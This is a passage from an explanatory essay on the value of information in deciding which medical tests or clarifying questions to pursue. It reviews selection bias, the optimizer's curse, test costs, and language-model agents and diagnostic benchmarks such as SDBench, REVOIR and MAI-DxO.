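Suppose doctors ordered the test only for patients with severe symptoms, in whom it finds 90% of cases, but among all patients it finds only 40%. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, a program trained on those records estimates that the test is worth 5.2 units. After a negative result, it estimates a 3% chance of disease and withholds treatment. The real chance is 15.8%, which is high enough that the patient should still be treated. Out of 100 such patients, withholding treatment after a negative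 result spares 64 healthy patients a loss of 10 units each but causes 12 sick patients to lose 60 units each. Using the test therefore causes an average loss of 0.8 units per patient, even though the test is free.

Checking the program against outcomes would reveal the mistake if the check included patients without severe symptoms. A program such as DIME, which learns from recorded reductions in loss, has the same problem if its records leave out those patients.

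Choosing among many estimates adds another error, even if each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that the option with the highest estimated value will tend to disappoint, because an overestimate helps an option to come first. In their example, a decision maker compares three options whose estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average disappointment depends on how far apart the true values are. The original paper understated most of these figures, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

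| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate grows with the number of features to choose from. If thirty features are all worthless and their estimated values are typically off by 0.5 units, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 1.0. A program would buy it at any price below that, then choose again from the remaining 29. Policies that plan ahead take the maximum estimated value at every step, so the overestimates can build up.

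Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how valuable options usually are. If true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and an estimate $v$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted estimate (with normal distributions) is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(v-\mu).$$

Shrinking the estimates toward the prior mean can change the ranking. With $\mu=0$ and $\tau=1$, a feature with an estimated value of 2 and an error of 2 falls to 0.4, while one with an estimate of 1.5 and an error of 0.5 falls only to 1.2. This correction depends on a reasonable prior, which someone has to supply or estimate from other features. Smith and Winkler wrote for decision analysts, whose estimates have the same problem.

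### What a test really costs

The standard AFA objective adds up a fixed price for each feature, and most experiments set every price to 1. Turney, in *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning*, lists six things that the cost of a test can depend on. The classical recursion can accommodate all of them by replacing the fixed cost $c_j$ with its expected value given everything observed and done so far. The difficulty is obtaining the numbers:

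| The cost depends on | Example | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tests | Two analyses of one blood sample | A price for each combination of tests |
| Earlier results | A price that varies with the patient's age | A price for each result |
| The true state | A stress test that can cause heart failure in people with heart disease | The chance and severity of harm in each state |
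| Side effects | An allergic reaction to a dye | The chance of a reaction and the loss it causes |
| The individual | A patient who dreads needles | That patient's own valuation |
| Timing | A result that arrives too late to help | The loss from each length of delay |

When tests share a cost, a myopic rule that evaluates them one at a time can reject tests that are worth doing together. Suppose drawing blood costs 2 and each of two analyses costs 0.5. Either analysis alone is worth 1.8 but costs 2.5, so the rule rejects both. Together they are worth 3.4 and cost 3. Ten tests have 1,023 possible combinations whose costs might need to be specified, but if the blood draw is the only shared cost, the cost of the draw and the ten individual test costs are enough to calculate them all.

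Delayed results remove the advantage of choosing tests in sequence. Suppose a positive first result calls for a test costing 10, a negative one calls for a test costing 4, and 34% of results are positive. A doctor who can wait for the first result spends an average of 6.04 on the second test. One who must order before it arrives pays 14 for both possible second tests. *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) describes Turney's rule for decision trees, which adds the cost of every test below a delayed test to the cost of that test. The classical calculation can also include the option of waiting, but someone must then specify how much harm a day's delay does.

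If a test is more dangerous for sick patients, its expected cost rises with the probability of disease. If the usual test costs 1 for a healthy patient and 5 for a sick one, the doctor should test when the probability of disease is between 5.8% and 38.9%, whereas a flat cost of 2 gave a range of 7.1% to 42.9%. A learned policy could be trained with such a cost just as easily, because its training cases include the true label. But if the test changes later measurements or the effect of treatment, adjusting its cost is not enough. The analyst also needs a model of the change, and the policy must be trained on records of patients with and without the test.

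Both approaches usually treat each patient separately. Von Kleist and colleagues point out that many test requests at once can overwhelm a hospital's staff. One patient's scan then delays everyone else in the queue, and a fixed price cannot account for that delay.

### Measuring again as things change

A patient's condition may also change between measurements. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance each day of developing a symptomless infection. Each night with an untreated infection costs 10 units. A perfect evening check costs 3 units, and treatment works immediately and costs nothing.

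| Check every | Average cost per day |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.00 |
| 2 days | 2.00 |
| 3 days | 1.97 |
| 4 days | 2.15 |

The best schedule is to test every third day. A rule based only on the coming night's harm would delay the test until the fourth evening, when the chance of infection first exceeds 30%, because it leaves out the harm a missed infection would do on later nights. If the daily risk were 2%, the best interval would be six days.

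The classical recursion handles this by updating the belief every day, even without a new observation. To do this, the analyst needs to know how quickly patients deteriorate and recover, and how accurate the check is. A learned policy can estimate those rates from records, but only if the records cover the right schedules. An analyst with daily measurements can test how well a program would predict from measurements every third day by hiding the others, but can't test daily measurement using records from every third day, because the other measurements were never taken.

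A measurement can also change the treatment. If a check on Tuesday led to antibiotics, the researcher cannot tell from the record how the infection would have developed without the check, and so has to model the treatment as well as the measurement.

### Where the classical numbers come from

Classical analysis avoids some of these problems by starting from stated probabilities, but someone has to supply them, and doctors' judgments of risk can be badly wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that a model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors tested, while one with 224 best predicted who would need treatment. The doctors weighted most of the 49 fairly well but neglected many others and gave too much weight to conspicuous symptoms such as chest pain.

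Acting on a mistaken probability can lose more than a test is worth. If the usual test costs 2 units and a patient has a 20% chance of disease, the doctor should test. A doctor who judges the chance to be 50% will treat without testing and lose 3.2 units per patient compared with the best plan. One who judges it to be 5% will send the patient home and lose 7.2. The calculation cannot reveal either error, because it uses the doctor's estimate as an input. Experience does not reliably correct the estimate either, since a doctor may never hear what happened to the patients who went home.

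Published error rates can be distorted too. Suppose every patient with a positive test result has a biopsy to check it, but only a tenth of those with a negative result do. Out of 100 patients, the biopsies would cover 18 sick and 16 healthy people with positive results, but on average only 0.2 sick and 6.4 healthy people with negative ones. The test would appear to have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 29%, instead of its true 90% and 80%. A decision model that used those figures would have the same selection problem as a program trained on hospital records. Von Kleist and colleagues' corrections would not solve it as they stand, because they assume that the true label is always recorded.

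Classical models also often assume that tests are conditionally independent, because modeling their dependence takes so many numbers. For the patient whose first test was positive, a second run costs 0.5. If the runs are independent, the second is worth 0.588, so the doctor should order it. But if the second run repeats the first result in half of patients, whatever the truth, it changes the treatment half as often and is worth only 0.294, less than it costs. Two positive results would also mean a 64% chance of disease instead of 84%, which matters if the treatment is dangerous.

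A model needs many more probabilities if it doesn't assume that test results are independent given the disease. For one disease and ten yes-or-no tests, a model that assumes independence needs 21 probabilities, while one that allows every possible dependence needs 2,047. For thirty tests, the numbers are 61 and about 2.1 billion. Analysts can reduce the larger number by specifying which tests depend on which, but then they have to judge those dependencies correctly.

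Analysts usually simplify the problem by modelling only a few tests and one or two diseases. This makes the calculation easy to check, but any test the analyst leaves out cannot be chosen. Von Kleist and colleagues note that a typical emergency department can diagnose thousands of diseases. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart-attack study used 16,405 yes-or-no characteristics. Even a model of a single disease that treated these characteristics as independent given disease status would need 32,811 probabilities, more than any expert could supply. Their training data contained only 5,188 tested visits, so they could not have estimated an unrestricted model either. They used methods that penalise complexity, along with information from the later health of untested patients.

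## Language models that decide whether to ask or test

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are another source of the probabilities that experts struggle to supply. A model can estimate how likely a disease is, or predict how a patient would answer a question, without a table of past cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) attribute the limited use of early diagnostic programs largely to the difficulty of collecting such probabilities from experts. Researchers now get them from language models and have gone back to calculating the value of information directly, even for loosely defined problems such as a request to book a flight.

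### Working out what a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, a paper on communication between people and AI agents, study programs that carry out tasks for a user. The user's request is often ambiguous, so the agent can either act on its best guess or ask a question first. The unknown state is what the user wants, and the cost of a question is the user's time and effort. At each turn, the agent does the following:

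1. The language model gives a probability to each possibility, such as each disease that a patient might have.
2. It suggests a few questions with a fixed set of answers, for example yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts the answer under each possibility. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation and states its probabilities again. The program finds the best action under the new probabilities and averages its expected payoff over the answers.
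5. From these averages, the program works out each question's net value and applies the myopic rule, asking the best question if its net value is positive and otherwise acting.

The rule accounts for the stakes, unlike a confidence threshold. Suppose a right answer earns $U$, a wrong one earns nothing, and the most likely answer has probability $p$. Perfect information is then worth $U(1-p)$. If a question costs 0.05, the agent should never ask once $p$ exceeds 95% when $U$ is 1, but asking may be worthwhile until $p$ reaches 99.5% when $U$ is 10.

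In one medical conversation with a reward of 10, the model assigned irritable bowel syndrome a 90% probability after nine questions, and a rule that stopped at 90% would have given that wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information rule continued to the thirteenth question and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation. In an animal-guessing game with a reward of 1, the value-of-information rule stopped after eight questions, when the model assigned the right answer a probability of only 55%. The 90% rule took seventeen questions to give the same answer.

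Dong and colleagues tested their rule on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping online from a deliberately vague request. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model choose when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and used the best one in the comparison. They report that their rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

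Their tables are less favourable to the rule. An alternative beat it in about five conditions, though in two of them by 0.02 or less. One headline result combines the scores from ten animal games and one medical case. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01 per question, the rule scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence limit. But asking 20 questions in every animal game and 10 in the medical case scored 14.40. At 0.05 per question, the rule beat the best alternative by 9.07 to 8.30 because it needed only about 11 questions per animal game.

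With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.20, the myopic rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. If the probabilities are correct, the rule does at least as well on average as acting immediately, so its lower score came either from chance or from errors in the model's estimates.

### How good are the stated probabilities?

Dong and colleagues checked how often the model's first choice was right at each level of stated confidence. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diseases.

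Step 4 can introduce a further error. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is, to average to the probability before the question. A language model that states new probabilities after each imagined answer may break this rule. Suppose it assigns a diagnosis a probability of 40%, then raises that to 50% after an irrelevant question, whatever the answer. If the reward for a correct diagnosis is 10, the program would value the question at 1, when its true value is 0.

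A simulation of device repair in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) shows how much the beliefs can matter. It compares an AI model's weights for the possible explanations with simply treating them all as equally likely. The total costs, including up to four diagnostic tests per device, were:

| How the program chose tests | AI's weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 8,500 | 7,960 |
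| By their value for the coming work | 8,069 | 7,978 |
| By information gain | 8,216 | 7,921 |

With the AI's weights, choosing tests by their value for the work was better than choosing them by information gain. But using equal weights and running no tests cost less than either method. Calculating the value of information reduced the damage from the AI's poor beliefs but did not fully make up for them.

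### Asking or being corrected

Acting can also be a way to learn, because a user may correct a mistake. REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) present in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, includes this possibility. Let $R(b)$ be the expected payoff of acting under belief $b$, and $b'$ the belief after an answer or a correction. In simplified form, the method compares

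$$V_{\text{ask}}=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b')\big]-c_{\text{ask}}\quad\text{with}\quad V_{\text{act}}(b)=R(b)+\mathbb{E}\big[R(b')-c_{\text{correct}}\big],$$

where the last term is zero if the user accepts the first attempt or cannot correct it. The agent asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher.

For example, suppose an assistant has a 60% chance of guessing what the user wants, success is worth 1, and asking a question or receiving a correction guarantees success but reduces the payoff by 0.2. Asking first yields 0.8. If the user cannot correct a mistake, acting yields only 0.6, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct it, acting yields 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, because a correction is needed only 40% of the time, so the assistant should act. But if a wrong action also causes damage worth 0.5, acting yields only 0.72, and the assistant should ask.

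In REVOIR, the language model writes a few guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation, so REVOIR does not need a list of possible intentions in advance.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tried REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR gave more accurate answers than agents that only reasoned about whether to ask. A version that maximised information gain was about as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini the information-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct an answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In a comparison using a smaller model, it was also the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Giving ordinary agents more time to reason made them ask fewer questions but didn't consistently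 improve their answers.

The second domain was a simulated kitchen, where an assistant prepares meals for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model that earlier researchers had trained for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, even though that agent had more answers to work with. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions.

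Like Dong and colleagues' rule, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and nobody has yet tested it with real users. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, gives the same one-step formula but notes that an answer can also change which actions the agent is allowed to take, whereas the classical calculation usually assumes a fixed set. If an agent needs approval to spend money, a "yes" from the user can be valuable even when the agent was already sure the user would agree.

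### When people ask

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) find in *Act or Clarify?* that people also ask more when the answer is worth more. In one experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, name only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. When the customer's taste was uncertain, participants asked more often if the list was long and tended to recite all of it if it was short.

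The researchers explain this with the EVPI. In their model, a partial answer earns 1 if it suits the customer and 0 otherwise, while a full list always earns 1 minus the effort of giving it. With the values that best fit the participants' choices, the EVPI is about 0.32 for a long list and an uncertain taste, 0.17 for a long list and a fairly predictable taste, and 0.11 for a short list in either case. A model in which people ask more as the EVPI rises fitted the choices better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the effort. It did not explain why participants favoured whichever type of drink came last in the story.

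In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty made people much more inclined to ask, but greater uncertainty had no further effect. People were also slightly more inclined to ask when the possible mistake was more serious. Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking, so the results show that people respond to the value of information but not how they weigh it against those drawbacks.

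### Ordering tests from a price list

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built SDBench to study the same choice in medicine. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals findings only in response to specific requests. Another model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to the true one to lead to appropriate treatment. A round of questions costs \$300, the price of a visit, and test prices come mainly from an American health system's price list.

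| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | \$2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | \$2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | \$7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | \$2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | \$4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | \$7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models that were current in early 2025. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model, here o3, play a panel of five doctors.

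The 21 physicians, all generalists, could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the published answers were online. In normal practice, they could have looked things up, consulted colleagues or referred the patient to a specialist. They saw only the 56 newest cases, while the programs' figures cover all 304, but this does not explain the gap because the programs tended to do better on those 56. Nori and colleagues ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison than an individual doctor. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) calls the contest the wrong question for the future of healthcare.

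None of the patients in SDBench is healthy or has a harmless condition, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A journal selected these patients for their puzzling illnesses, and a test for a rare disease is worth much more in them than in patients at an ordinary clinic. The costs and accuracy in the table therefore do not show whether MAI-DxO would order the right tests at such a clinic.

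### Does MAI-DxO calculate a value of information?

MAI-DxO divides diagnosis among a panel of five roles. The first lists the three most likely diseases with their probabilities and revises them after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work. The panel gives its diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold.

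This procedure does not compute $V_{\text{look}}-V_{\text{now}}$. The panel does not have to state how likely each test result is, and it has no figure for the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Nori and colleagues criticise plain o3 for ordering reasonable tests instead of those that reduce uncertainty most per dollar. That standard is Norton's rule for decision trees, stated in words, and it also leaves out the harm from errors.

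The imitation can still save money. One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as a likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of \$3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first, confirmed the answer with a few tests, and reached the correct diagnosis for \$795.

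Choosing among MAI-DxO's own settings, though, requires a payoff. The most accurate setting costs \$4,787 more per case than the one with a budget and correctly diagnoses 5.6 more cases in every 100, which works out to about \$85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the diagnosis would help the patient, which SDBench does not measure.

*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) also argues that free-form requests make systems like MAI-DxO harder to audit, and its model chooses from a fixed hierarchy of evidence instead. Another approach is to train the model to investigate cases. On 100 hard cases in *MedAction* (2026), training raised a model's accuracy from 46% to 70%, while the average cost of its tests rose only from \$841 to \$1,011. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 62% accuracy at an average test cost of \$1,162.

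### Results that nobody recorded

Doctors and programs often asked SDBench's gatekeeper for tests that the original doctors had not ordered. At first it replied that the result was not available, which hinted that the request was off track. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent results that fitted the case, without saying they were invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including some with invented results, and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but found none that gave away the diagnosis.

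Invented results can still make a test look more or less valuable than it is. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) studied this with records from 27,489 emergency admissions. Telling a simulator the diagnosis barely changed how strongly its laboratory results pointed to that diagnosis. Simulators that worked from instructions, as SDBench's does, retained only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, depending on the simulator and the measure used.

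Invented results may nevertheless be easier for an agent to use. Zhu and colleagues tested one agent on 175 cases of conditions that doctors usually diagnose from laboratory tests. Its top five diagnoses included the right one 8 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones. A plausible reason is that the simulator replaced unusual results with textbook ones. The finding was exploratory, and the study did not test SDBench's own gatekeeper.

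They found a larger distortion in the description an agent reads at the start. Four language models picked the right diagnosis out of 50 in 25.4% of cases when given information recorded around arrival, and in 39.7% when given summaries of the kind benchmarks use. Writers who know the diagnosis may select details that point to it. The gap is an upper limit on this effect, because the arrival records leave out what a doctor would have learned by talking to the patient. A description that reveals more than it should makes an immediate diagnosis more likely to be right, and so tends to make further tests look less valuable.

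### Newer models and real patients

Language models have improved since SDBench appeared, but choosing what to ask and test remains difficult. *KlinikeBench* (2026) uses a strict standard of success that covers more than the diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 met this standard in 29.4% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%. One specially trained model gave the right diagnosis in 44% of tasks but met the standard in only 10%.

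*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the value of information on real patients. Its benchmark contains 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain that led to hospital admission. The program starts with the arrival record and pays for each test at American Medicare prices. If it requests a test that the original doctors did not order, it still pays and is told that no result exists. This avoids invented results, but it penalises reasonable alternatives to the doctors' choices and reveals which tests they left out.

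The researchers ran ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 400 of these cases. The best model was right about half the time. It also had the lowest median cost, \$105, so its accuracy did not come from ordering more tests. Every model missed at least 24% of the time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks. Four Chinese emergency physicians scored lower than most of the models and spent more, but they worked from translated records of American patients, and each saw different cases.

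Each model also diagnosed the same patients from the arrival information alone and from the whole record. The difference between the two scores is the value of the recorded evidence, before costs. When the models had to choose their own tests, most achieved between two fifths and four fifths of that gain.

Some of the loss came from poor test selection. Models often looked at one measurement of troponin, a sign of heart damage, when three were available and the change over time mattered. Others repeatedly ordered the same unavailable test until they ran out of turns. But in 45% of the failed cases, the model also failed when it had the whole record, so better test selection alone would probably not have fixed those cases.
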